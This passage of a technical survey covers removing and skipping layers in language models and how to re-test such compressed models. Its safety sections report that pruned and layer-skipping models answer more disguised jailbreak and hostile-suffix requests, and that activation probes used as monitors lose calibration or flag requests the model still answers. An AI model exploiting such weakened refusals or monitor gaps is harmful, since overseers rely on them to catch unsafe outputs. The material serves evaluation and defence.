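| Seven removed, then healed | 74% | 59% | 49.5% |

Compounding errors explain only part of the loss. Most of it appears in a single step, where the healed model's next-token scores are already well below the full model's. When it has to write the answer out, the healed model loses about a fifth of its correct answers, not much more than the sixth that the full model loses. Errors then compound, so the weaker steps do more harm in longer tasks.

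Shrestha and colleagues also had another model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen and 100 from the healed one. Logic errors accounted for 67 of the full model's wrong answers and 66 of the healed model's, while purely arithmetical errors rose from 14 to 23. They conclude that a larger share of failures now comes from calculation. But the healed model gets about 71% of the questions wrong, compared with 11% for the full model, so its reasoning also got much worse. Per 100 questions, logic errors rose from about 7 to about 47, and purely arithmetical errors rose from between 1 and 2 to about 16.

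### How much healing restores

The study's main healing method was to train the pruned model on answers written by the unpruned one. This worked much better than training on a dataset's own answers. In Llama with eight layers removed, it raised the average share of the original score kept on generative tasks from 32% to 63%. The table shows the share each model kept after losing about a quarter of its layers, chosen by Block Influence, and being healed this way. MBPP+ is a second coding test.

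| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |

Correct guesses inflate the multiple-choice column. If only accuracy above chance counts, Qwen keeps about 64% on these tests instead of 81%. This is still well above its 47% average on the four generated tasks, but the gap is half as large. Summarisation can also degrade, as Mistral's last figure shows, even though it survived most single-layer removals.

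Training on about ten times the data raised the share of its original GSM8K score that Qwen kept from 33% to 54%, but lowered the share for MBPP+ from 40% to 26%. The average over the four tasks barely changed. Training all the weights on GSM8K's training problems raised accuracy to at most 65.2% in Qwen and 51.5% in Llama, still far below the full models.

Even very long healing may not restore what a pruned model has lost. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it solved only 23.9% of GSM8K problems. This is weaker evidence because the model's developers reported better results after later training stages, which the public version lacks.

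Light pruning is a better trade-off. Removing three of Llama's 32 layers made it 1.13 times as fast, and after healing it kept 80% of its scores on generated tasks. Removing eight made it 1.30 times as fast, and it kept 63%.

### Refusing unsafe requests

Pruning can also make a chat model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 unsafe prompts and 100 benign ones. The full models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones between 29% and 51%. Scores for maths and for function calling, where the model has to name the right software tool and its arguments, fell to 7% or less of their original values in every model.

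Some of the lost refusals may reflect a general loss of coherence. The scoring program looked for refusal phrases at the start of each response, and Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the other responses were harmful. A pruned model that can't write a sensible refusal may not be able to write useful instructions for a crime either. Healing is riskier because it can restore useful answers without restoring refusals.

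The healing data strongly affects what a pruned model recovers. Dhoka and colleagues used six sets of examples, with answers written by the unpruned model. Only one set was meant to teach safety, and it mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The other five mostly teach the model to follow instructions, so a mixture without the safety set contains many examples of compliance and few, if any, of refusal.

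Qwen2.5 1.5B shows the effect most clearly. The full model refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of benign ones. After healing with equal amounts of all six sets, the model was again too cautious and refused 59% of benign prompts. When healed with a mixture containing no safety data instead, it refused only 6% of benign prompts, but also only 50% of unsafe ones. In SmolLM2, switching from equal shares to another mixture lowered refusals from 21% to 8% on benign prompts and from 75% to 43% on unsafe ones.

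A combined safety score can miss that a pruned model refuses fewer unsafe prompts. Dhoka and colleagues averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of benign prompts answered. The full Qwen scored 73% and the pruned version healed without safety data scored 72%, although the full model answered only 3% of the unsafe prompts and the pruned one answered half.

The refusal rates for benign and unsafe prompts don't have to fall equally. In a third mixture, each ability's share of the data was proportional to how much pruning had damaged it. With this mixture, Qwen refused 9% of benign prompts and about 68% of unsafe ones, the latter estimated from its combined score. These figures are approximate because there were only 100 prompts of each kind, but they suggest that a mixture can remove most needless refusals and keep many of the warranted ones.

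General quality scores cannot replace refusal tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared the two across 51 combinations of model and quantization method and found that retained quality did not reliably indicate retained safety.

Finding the refusal mechanism inside a pruned model isn't enough to show that the model refuses as reliably as before. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that a single direction in the residual stream still controlled refusal in Llama chat models after half of their individual weights were set to zero. In four of five pruned models, the best estimate of this direction came from a different layer or token position than before pruning, which didn't happen in any of four quantized models. Even in the fifth pruned model, where the layer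 and position stayed the same, the success rate of attacks that add a hostile suffix to the prompt rose from 1% to 13%.

### Do old probes and SAEs still work?

No published study appears to have tested an unchanged probe or SAE on a model with whole layers removed. We have to infer the likely effects from how the model's hidden states change, with help from studies of fine-tuning and of pruning individual weights.

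If an engineer deletes layers l to l + n − 1 and changes nothing else, all states up to the cut stay exactly the same for any given text, so probes and SAEs there give the same results as before. The layer after the cut now receives x(l) instead of x(l + n). *Ghosted Layers* (2026) calls this difference the boundary activation gap, and it equals the sum of the deleted layers' writes. The altered input changes what later layers compute, so the error spreads, as *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) also describes.

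A linear probe computes a score w·x + b, where w is a learned direction and b is a constant. If Δ is the sum of the missing writes, the score of a probe at the cut falls by w·Δ. If this amount is about the same for every input, the probe still ranks inputs correctly, but its alarm threshold is wrong. If the amount differs between harmful and harmless inputs, the ranking can fail too.

Choosing layers with similar inputs and outputs doesn't rule out either problem. In the three-number example, deleting layer A would reverse the answer probe, and deleting layer C would keep the alarm from going off.

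Pruning is likely to change the length of hidden states in practice. *Prune&Comp* (2025) found that every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increases the average size of the activations, in one case by more than 70%, so the states after a removed layer will tend to be too small. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each coordinate by a ratio measured on calibration text, which lowers the pruned model's perplexity. The same correction might help a probe, but this would have to be tested on the probe itself.

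Healing can also change the states before the cut, because it often trains adapters in every layer. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how such training affects unchanged probes in two models that had kept all their layers. AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests after LoRA fine-tuning and in 54% after QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on a quantized model. Quantization alone caused such a drop in 1.9% of tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ordinary probes degraded much more after refusal training than after quantization.

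The information had usually survived, since probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also fitted a linear map from the new states to the old ones on unlabelled text, which repaired all 111 failing cases in one set of tests. The same method could be tried on a pruned model, but it requires choosing which old depth corresponds to each new one. Matching layers by their original numbers, though the obvious choice, may not be the best, because CKA matched the last layer of Shi and colleagues' pruned Llama to very different depths depending on the tokens compared.

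A good AUC doesn't guarantee that a probe will work well at a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the underlying model. In the worst case, the probe flagged 15.12% of benign prompts, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main tests. In the nine tests from the first phase, resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. Shire and Kim also cite a study of models with two of every four weights set to zero, in which a harm probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts.

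A working harm probe does not show that the model still refuses harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models, some of which had become more willing to answer such requests. In every model, the original probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. After healing, a monitor may therefore correctly flag a request that the model still answers.

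For SAEs, the closest evidence comes from pruning individual weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that SAEs from the full model worked almost as well on a pruned model as SAEs trained on it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, a method that keeps large weights with strong inputs. A published SAE then left only 2.4% of the variance in the states unexplained, up from 1.1% before pruning. Borobia and colleagues conclude that engineers can keep using such SAEs. However, pruning had raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so the SAE reconstructed the states accurately even though the model no longer worked.

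*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) tested whether SAE features could still be used to change what a model does after the smallest half of its weights were removed. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a score for how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions fell only from 0.989 to 0.964. But a score for switching off features to remove a false association, such as one between gender and profession, fell from 0.305 to 0.130. Pruning with Wanda instead lowered that score less, to 0.240. An SAE that reconstructs a depth-pruned model's states well would need the same kind of test.

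### What to re-test

Anyone who compresses a model should compare it with the original on the following points. These checks should come after the last change to the model, because healing or quantization can invalidate earlier results.

- **The real task, written out in full.** Answers should be as long as in normal use. Maths, code and function calling deserve attention first, even if multiple-choice scores look fine.
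- **Single steps.** A few hundred short sums, missing brackets or small pieces of structured output can show whether basic abilities have gone.
- **Individual answers.** Counting how many switch between right and wrong reveals changes that cancel out in the average.
- **Refusals of unsafe and benign prompts, as two separate rates.** With 100 prompts of each kind, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Attacks such as hostile suffixes need their own test.
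- **The layer each tool reads.** Deleting layers usually renumbers the rest, so a probe attached to layer 20 may now read what used to be layer 25.
- **Probes at the threshold in use.** This means measuring false alarms and missed detections as well as AUC. A 1% false-alarm rate gives only about ten alarms in 1,000 benign prompts, so the sample has to be large.
- **SAE features in use.** If people rely on switching features off, they should check that doing so still has the intended effect and leaves other behaviour alone.

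## Skipping layers and stopping early

Pruning removes the same layers for every token. Another option is to keep all the layers but run fewer of them for some tokens, on the theory that the end of a stock phrase needs less computation than the last digit of a calculation. Early exit stops at some layer and predicts the token from that layer's output. Layer skipping leaves out individual layers and continues with the next ones. Both methods save time but not memory, because every layer has to stay loaded.

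### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Early exit needs a way to turn a half-finished state into a token. The simplest is the logit lens. If h is the residual stream at some depth, N the model's final normalisation and W the output matrix, which gives every vocabulary item a score, then

logit lens(h) = N(h) W

In effect, this sets the writes of all the remaining layers to zero. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first applies a matrix A and an offset b learned for that depth:

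tuned lens(h) = N(Ah + b) W

Training adjusts A and b until the resulting probabilities match the model's own final ones as closely as possible. The model itself doesn't change.

The correction makes a large difference. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens is so biased towards some vocabulary items that its average prediction is 4 to 5 bits away from the model's at most depths. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are 0.0068 bits apart. In OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction at more than half the layers is often the last token the model read.

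Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared several corrections to the state halfway through Qwen2.5 0.5B. Kaplan counted an early guess as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. The logit lens produced an acceptable guess at most 1.4% of the time. Rotating the state first raised this to between 5% and 10%, and rescaling it as well raised it to between 35% and 47%. Using an unrestricted matrix instead gave 61% to 78%. Much of the information was therefore already present halfway through the model.

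Neighbouring layers can often share a correction. When Belrose and colleagues applied each tuned lens in Pythia 12B to other layers, the loss rose only modestly at nearby ones. It tended to rise less when the two layers had more similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78), which describe how the coordinates of their states vary together. However, a lens trained on a layer after the point where two unusually large coordinates appear in the stream did worse on earlier layers than a lens from an earlier layer did on later ones. Similarity is the same in both directions, so no similarity score could have shown which direction would work better.

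### Stopping when the model is confident

Under the usual exit rule, the system emits the readout's most likely token if that token's probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise runs the remaining layers.

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why it is hard to decide when to stop. While Llama 1 7B was writing a Python function, its top prediction for one token was "range" as early as layer 7. The prediction changed between layers 22 and 26, then returned to "range", so stopping at layer 7 would have given the right token but stopping at layer 23 would not. Tokens in this example needed an average of 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule that took no time to run would have saved only about a quarter of the computation.

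Shallow layers can also assign high confidence to wrong predictions. To counter this, *SpecBound* (Wen and Feng, 2026) divides the scores at layer l of L by 1 + 0.2(1 − l/L) before converting them into probabilities. This lowers the confidence of early layers most and leaves the last layer unchanged.

Kaplan tested whether layer similarity could decide when a token can stop early with less computation, since a state that has stopped changing may have settled on its token. Similarity had rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11 with whether the early guess was acceptable, and choosing exits by it was no better than choosing them at random. Similar neighbouring states may still help an engineer find layers that matter little on average, even though they didn't help identify which tokens could stop. Confidence worked much better, but computing it requires the output matrix, which takes as much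 computation as 5 layers in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.4 in a 7-billion-parameter one.

The savings depend heavily on the text. With the threshold set so that 90% of early answers were acceptable, the 1.5-billion-parameter model could exit at half depth for 96% of tokens in arithmetic problems, 22% in English explanations and 8% in Chinese explanations of the same topics. On a laptop, exit rates of 26% to 60% made the 7-billion-parameter model 1.12 to 1.35 times as fast.

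Early exit did obvious damage to arithmetic. Three models solved all 60 problems when they ran in full, but with early exit at a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. With the threshold raised to 0.85, they solved 11, 34 and 40. Yet the model that solved 12 had an acceptance rate of 87% on arithmetic, its highest on any of seven kinds of text. Perhaps five of the 200 or so tokens in a response carry the answer, so getting them wrong barely affects the average.

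A high rate of early agreement doesn't justify deleting the second half of a model. An early correct guess means that later layers didn't change the top choice for that token, but they may be essential for the next one. When Kaplan made the 0.5-billion-parameter model produce every token from half depth, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178, and the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. Each bad token became part of the context for the next, making the readout less reliable.

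### The missing cache entries

Even after a token's prediction has settled, each later layer stores a key and a value vector for it, which attention uses when the model processes later tokens. If a token exits at layer 14, layers 15 onwards have no keys or values for it. Pruning doesn't cause this problem, because the deleted layers don't run for later tokens either.

*River-LLM* (2026) describes the usual workarounds for the keys and values that are missing when a token exits early. One restricts where tokens may exit, so that no token needs an entry that an earlier token skipped. Another computes the missing entries later, which loses part of the saving. A third copies the exit state to the skipped layers and computes approximate keys and values from it.

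A layer's keys and values can matter far more than the skipped computation. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) describes a system for Llama 3 8B Instruct that skips most of a layer's work but still computes its keys and values. The system solved 66.6% of grade-school maths problems, while a version without those keys and values solved only 0.8%. Comparing a token's state before and after a layer can't detect this dependence, because the model uses the keys and values to process other tokens.

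### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

Self-speculative decoding avoids both wrong tokens and missing entries by checking every early guess. It works in rounds:

1. The first E layers generate a draft of d tokens, one after another.
2. The remaining layers process all the drafted positions together, which gives the full model's choice at each one and fills in the cache.
3. The system keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, replaces the wrong token with the full model's choice, and starts a new round.

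If the model always picks its most probable token, drafting does not change the text. The method saves time because a pass that checks several tokens moves each weight into the processor's fast memory only once, and moving weights takes most of the time per token when a model serves one user.

To work out the speed-up, let L be the number of layers and a the chance that the full model agrees with a draft token, given that it agreed with all the earlier ones in the round. Drafting takes dE layer-steps and checking takes L − E. Every round yields at least one token, because a rejected first guess is replaced. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on up to d tokens. The expected yield is

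1 + a + a² + … + a^(d−1) = (1 − a^d) / (1 − a)

Ordinary generation takes L layer-steps per token, so

speed-up = L(1 − a^d) / [(1 − a)(dE + L − E)]

Wen and Feng leave out the replacement token, so their formula is the one above multiplied by a. For a 32-layer model, the version above gives the following results.

| Chance of agreement | Exit at 8, draft of 4 | Exit at 8, draft of 12 | Exit at 16, draft of 4 |
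|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.24× | 0.67× | 0.87× |
| 80% | 1.69× | 1.24× | 1.18× |
| 90% | 1.97× | 1.91× | 1.38× |

In the middle row's first column, for instance, a round takes 4 × 8 + 24 = 56 layer-steps, or 1.75 full passes, and yields 2.95 tokens. Long drafts help only when agreement is high, because all drafted tokens after the first mistake are discarded. The formula ignores the output matrix and other overheads, so real systems should do somewhat worse.

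Published acceptance rates can't always be used as *a* in this formula. Elhoushi and colleagues report 68.9% acceptance for Llama 2 7B with an exit at layer 8 and drafts of 12 tokens. With *a* set to 68.9%, the formula predicts a slowdown to 0.85×, but they measured a speed-up of 1.86×. Their figure appears to be the number of tokens accepted divided by all tokens drafted, including those discarded only because an earlier one was wrong. That share corresponds to an *a* of about 94%, for which the formula predicts a speed-up of 2.3×.

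### LayerSkip and its successors

LayerSkip made early exits more accurate by changing how the model is trained. Training skips layers at random, with a probability that rises from zero in the first layer to 10% or 20% in the last. It also adds a loss for predictions made from earlier layers with the model's ordinary output matrix.

After further training on 52 billion tokens, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 8.1 on Wikipedia text at its middle layer, compared with 1,900 for the original model. The middle layer still answered only 4% of a set of open-ended factual questions, compared with 23% at full depth. Exiting at layer 8 without checks made the model 3.7 times as fast but ruined its summaries. With checks, the summaries were as good as the original model's.

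These results come from retrained models and may not hold for others. Ordinary training seems to make it harder to read predictions from middle layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of text, its final perplexity fell but its middle-layer perplexity rose sharply, unless they added the early-exit loss. In the original Llama 3 8B, which saw more text than Llama 2, middle-layer perplexity was 110,000. LayerSkip reduced it to 12.2, but the full model's score on grade-school maths fell from 54.2% to 45.0%.

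Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KnapSpec*, applied DEL, a method that drafts from early exits, to eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models without such training. DEL slowed generation in all 24 of their main tests, to between 0.68 and 0.99 times the normal speed, and the full model often rejected nearly every draft.

Drafts that skip layers throughout the model work better on ordinary models than drafts that stop early, since they can include the last layers, which prepare the state for the output matrix. An early example was Draft & Verify, which reached speedups of up to 1.99× on Llama 2 models, according to *ConfLayers* (2026). KnapSpec chooses attention parts and MLPs separately, and skips more attention as the text grows longer, because attention then takes more time. It was faster than normal generation in all 24 tests.

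KnapSpec chooses what to skip by cosine similarity, but it compares the shortened model's states with those the full model has at the same depth, which is different from comparing neighbouring layers. Cha and colleagues prove that the two models pick the same token if their final states x′ and x have equal length and

cos(x, x′) ≥ 1 − m² / (2‖x‖²D²)

Here m is the gap between the two highest scores in the full model, and D is the largest distance between the winning token's output vector and any other token's. If m is 0.2 times ‖x‖D, a cosine of 0.98 is enough. If m is 0.02 times ‖x‖D, the cosine must be at least 0.9998. The theorem's condition is hardest to satisfy when the top two scores are close. A poor choice does less harm here than in pruning, because the check catches wrong tokens and the user loses only time.

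| Study | What it trains | Speed-up | Checks every early token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhoushi and colleagues | The whole model | 1.34–2.16× | Yes |
| Wen and Feng | An output head for each layer | 1.93–2.16×, averaged over tasks | Yes |
| Cha and colleagues | Nothing | 1.06–1.47× | Yes |
| *River-LLM* | Nothing | 1.71–2.16× | No |
| Kaplan | One readout | 1.12–1.35× | No |

The figures come from different models, tasks and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of which method is fastest. Wen and Feng used Vicuna and CodeLlama models from 2023, whose middle layers may be easier to read than those of newer models. Kaplan reports the River-LLM range for maths and coding, and also notes that speculative decoding with a separate small draft model often doubles the speed on a single user's machine. Self-speculation is therefore attractive mainly because it doesn't need a second model in memory.

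### Whether later layers are spare

Belrose and colleagues tested the importance of individual layers more directly by skipping each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, and measuring the loss on general text. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other layer barely raised the loss.

This is good evidence that the model can, on average, tolerate losing one layer at a time. It is weak evidence about losing several, and Kim and Lim did much more damage to the same model when they removed neighbouring pairs of layers. The layers also weren't idle, since Belrose and colleagues found that each layer's update pointed in a direction that lowered the loss at least 95% of the time.

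An average can also hide layers that a model uses mainly for hard problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for this and found no sign that models rely on more layers for harder questions. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, argue that such tests were too loose, because they averaged over many tokens and had less control over difficulty. Curth and colleagues used short family stories in which the model has to combine between 2 and 10 relationships, such as "son" and "sister", and give a one-word answer, so all the computation of interest happens before a single output token.

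In the smaller models, the logit lens began to show correct answers at about the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers to easy stories began to appear several layers earlier than correct answers to hard ones. So the layer at which these models can safely stop early probably depends on how hard the question is.

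Curth and colleagues also traced how information moves between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, copied a single state from the original run into the altered one, and checked whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the final token earlier, except when the stories contained more varied relationships. The models combined relationships over more layers in longer stories.

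Fine-tuning on the task made the pattern clearer. When all their weights were retrained, GPT-2 and Pythia models, especially the larger ones, found answers to easy stories in earlier layers than answers to hard ones, but they lost their general language ability. Models trained with LoRA kept that ability and, according to the logit lens, solved easy and hard stories at similar depths, although they too used more layers to combine information in longer stories. The evidence for ordinary pretrained models is limited, but it is enough reason not to rely on a test of easy questions when deciding whether to drop late layers.

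### Refusal when depth varies

Skipping layers can weaken a model's refusals while leaving many benchmark scores almost unchanged. Li and Harris compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with FlexiDepth, a version that skips whole layers in the second half of the model for some tokens. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.3% to 41.7%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 67.0% to 65.5%. DiffSkip, which skips MLPs, gave harmful answers to 31.3% of the requests, though it got stuck in loops in 92% of its responses. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, both systems gave harmful answers less than 3% of the time, so a test without disguised requests could miss the problem.

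Skipping layers did most of its damage while the model was reading the prompt. Harmful answers fell to 9.6% when FlexiDepth ran every layer during that phase, but only to 36.4% when it ran every layer just while writing the answer. However, running every layer only for the prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from 12.0% to 27.6%. Running every layer in both phases brought harmful answers to 7.6% and needless refusals to 7.2%, but saved no computation.

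The choice of layers mattered as well as the number. In a separate test, FlexiDepth answered half the requests harmfully. Restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 while the model processed the prompt cut that share to 21.9%. Restoring only layer 23 cut it to 46.9%, and restoring only layer 32 had no effect.

These layers seem to affect how the model responds to a harmful request more than whether it recognises one. A probe at layer 16 already separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUC of 0.946. Among 200 harmful prompts, there were 62 that a probe at layer 20 still classified as harmful but that the model gave a harmful answer to. In one case, skipping layer 21 turned a refusal to write a fake news report into compliance. Such reversals were rare. In the paired tests, skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged. Still, they show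 that with optional layers, as after healing, the model may comply with a harmful request even when a monitor correctly flags it.

SafeDepth adds a small network trained to choose the layers each token needs for a safe answer, and another that stands in for each skipped layer. The original weights don't change. During training, when an answer is unsafe, the method changes individual layer choices, generates the answer again and trains on the changes that made it safe.

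The result is safer than FlexiDepth but much less safe than the full model. On a set of human-written jailbreaks, harmful answers fell from FlexiDepth's 55.4% to 25.3%, compared with 9.0% for the original Llama. On WildJailbreak the rate was still 30.2%, about the same as DiffSkip's. Accuracy on MMLU dropped to 58.8%.

The saving also depends on the request. SafeDepth needed 30% less computation than the full model on grade-school maths, but 35% more on WildJailbreak, where its responses were about twice as long. A refusal takes few tokens, so a system that skips layers but complies can use more computation than a full model that refuses.

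In models that run the same layers repeatedly, refusal can also depend on the number of repetitions. Safety tests for any model with variable depth should therefore use the same exit thresholds, skipping rules and repetition limits as the deployed system.

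## Deciding whether depth divides into stages

In FlexiDepth, restoring layer 18 made the model's answers much safer, while restoring layer 32 had no effect, so a layer's position matters. Many researchers go further and divide a model's depth into stages, contiguous ranges of layers that each do one kind of work. If such stages exist, an engineer could prune within a stage but not across its boundaries, and analyse its layers as one unit. If layers instead change gradually from first to last, any division into stages is only a convenience.

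### What would count as a stage

A range of layers counts as a stage only if its layers are interchangeable, or at least share a function that layers outside it lack. More than one measure should also change sharply at its edges.

Without the condition about edges, gradual drift would count as stages. If every layer rotated the residual stream by 5 degrees in the same plane, neighbouring states would have a cosine similarity of 0.996, states ten layers apart 0.64, and states eighteen layers apart 0. A clustering program set to find three groups would still return three groups of similar states, even though every layer applies the same rotation.

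Dividing the layers into thirds in advance and then describing each third has the same flaw. If a property rises steadily from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, its averages over the thirds are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. These look like three distinct stages, and so would the thirds of any model whose layers change at all with depth.

### Deleting and swapping layers

The best-known division, from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), has four stages. The researchers first tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of varied text after either deleting a single layer or swapping two adjacent layers. Without fine-tuning, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and models with more layers were more robust.

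This range presumably leaves out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic and made the predictions extremely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Deleting or swapping the layers in between did little harm. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

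In the middle of the models, swapping did less harm than deleting. The algebra suggests why. With g for a layer's write, running layer i before layer j instead of after it changes the result by

[g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)] − [g_i(h + g_j(h)) − g_i(h)]

Each bracket is an interaction of the kind Kim and Lim measured. Swapping two layers changes the stream only by the difference between their two interactions, whereas deleting a layer removes everything it writes to the stream. A harmless swap therefore shows that the order of the two layers matters little, but not that they do the same work. For example, a layer that records a text's language and one that records its topic could run in either order. To test whether two layers share a function, a researcher has to replace one with a copy of the other.

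### The evidence for four stages

Lad and colleagues call their first stage detokenization, because early layers seem to join tokens into words and names. They found that attention in early layers goes disproportionately to the five preceding tokens, and that attention writes more than the MLPs in the first few layers. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token. They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, that layer's MLP receives only the current token.

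The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds up a description of the text without settling on a next token. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction in these layers. Most of the other evidence comes from earlier studies by other researchers. Probes for places and dates improve greatly across these layers, though smoothly, and edits to stored facts suggest that the MLPs there are important for recalling those facts.

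Prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the model. Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix, which gives the neuron's effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Across 11 models, including some from Microsoft's Phi family, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of depth. As they became more common, the logit lens's predictions moved closer to the model's final predictions.

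To test whether these neurons work as a group, they trained probes to predict whether the next token ends a word in "-ing". Probes on several neurons did better than probes on any single one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This supports the idea that the neurons work together, but it is not evidence about where the stage begins.

In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and MLP outputs are largest. Lad and colleagues call this residual sharpening because they think the model is removing features it no longer needs. In Pythia models, the prediction sometimes becomes less certain in these layers, so they may also correct overconfidence.

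The evidence for boundaries near the two ends of the model is stronger than the evidence for one at the midpoint. Lad and colleagues describe sharp rises in damage at the ends. Their evidence for the midpoint comes mainly from the logit lens and the neuron counts, which both use the output matrix. Both would shift together if the residual stream merely changed into the format that this matrix normally receives. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found signs of this change in two 32-billion-parameter models. A trained lens recovered the model's final choice at about 20% of positions from the first layer on, while the logit lens recovered almost nothing until late in the model.

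Csordás and colleagues object to part of the evidence for detokenization. Attention to nearby tokens declines gradually with depth, but they argue this might only mean that later layers attend to tokens further back or to more tokens. Lad and colleagues themselves call the boundaries between stages fuzzy. They add that several stages can run at once, and that averages over many tokens can hide how the model processes a particular kind of token.

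### A change at the midpoint

The best evidence for a boundary in the middle comes from Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues found that several measures changed at about the same depth. Writes became smaller relative to the residual stream, especially those from attention. Their direction also changed. After a short stretch near the start that mostly reinforced the stream, layers in the first half mainly erased parts of it, while layers after the middle mainly strengthened what was already there.

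The skipping experiments are more informative because they change the model instead of only observing it. Csordás and colleagues recorded every layer's write on a prompt, ran the prompt again without layer s, and computed for each later layer l

effect of s on l = ‖new write of l − original write of l‖ / ‖original write of l‖

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still register. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers wrote considerably, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect.

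Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only for tokens up to some position and measured the effect only on later tokens. Layers in the second half, except a few at the very top, had almost no effect on them. At around the same depth, the logit lens's top five tokens also began to match the model's final top five. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

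Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, so the other layers still stored their keys and values. The results therefore don't show that later tokens can do without the second half's keys and values, which proved vital in Li and Harris's tests.

The midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B comes closer to meeting the condition for an edge than any other proposed boundary inside a model. The skipping results don't depend on the output matrix, and they agree with the change in the direction of the writes. The main weakness is that most of the results come from ten maths problems. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers which build directly on each other's writes are not always close together, so the halves are not self-contained.

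### Harder problems and larger models

If later layers combined the results of earlier ones, problems with more steps should make more use of late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is layer l's average effect on later layers' writes at future tokens. A four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would have a depth score of 2. The score hardly changed with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to chain together. They used 20 examples at each level.

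Another experiment replaced a single token's state at a single depth with an average, uninformative state. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B depended on every token's state until about the middle of the model and hardly at all after that. Numbers needed for later steps of the calculation didn't stay important to a greater depth than the others. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts.

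In Curth and colleagues' more controlled stories, several larger models reached the answers to hard questions in later layers. The midpoint may therefore be a reasonable average, but not the depth at which every problem is solved.

In the last experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared two models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way through each model. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

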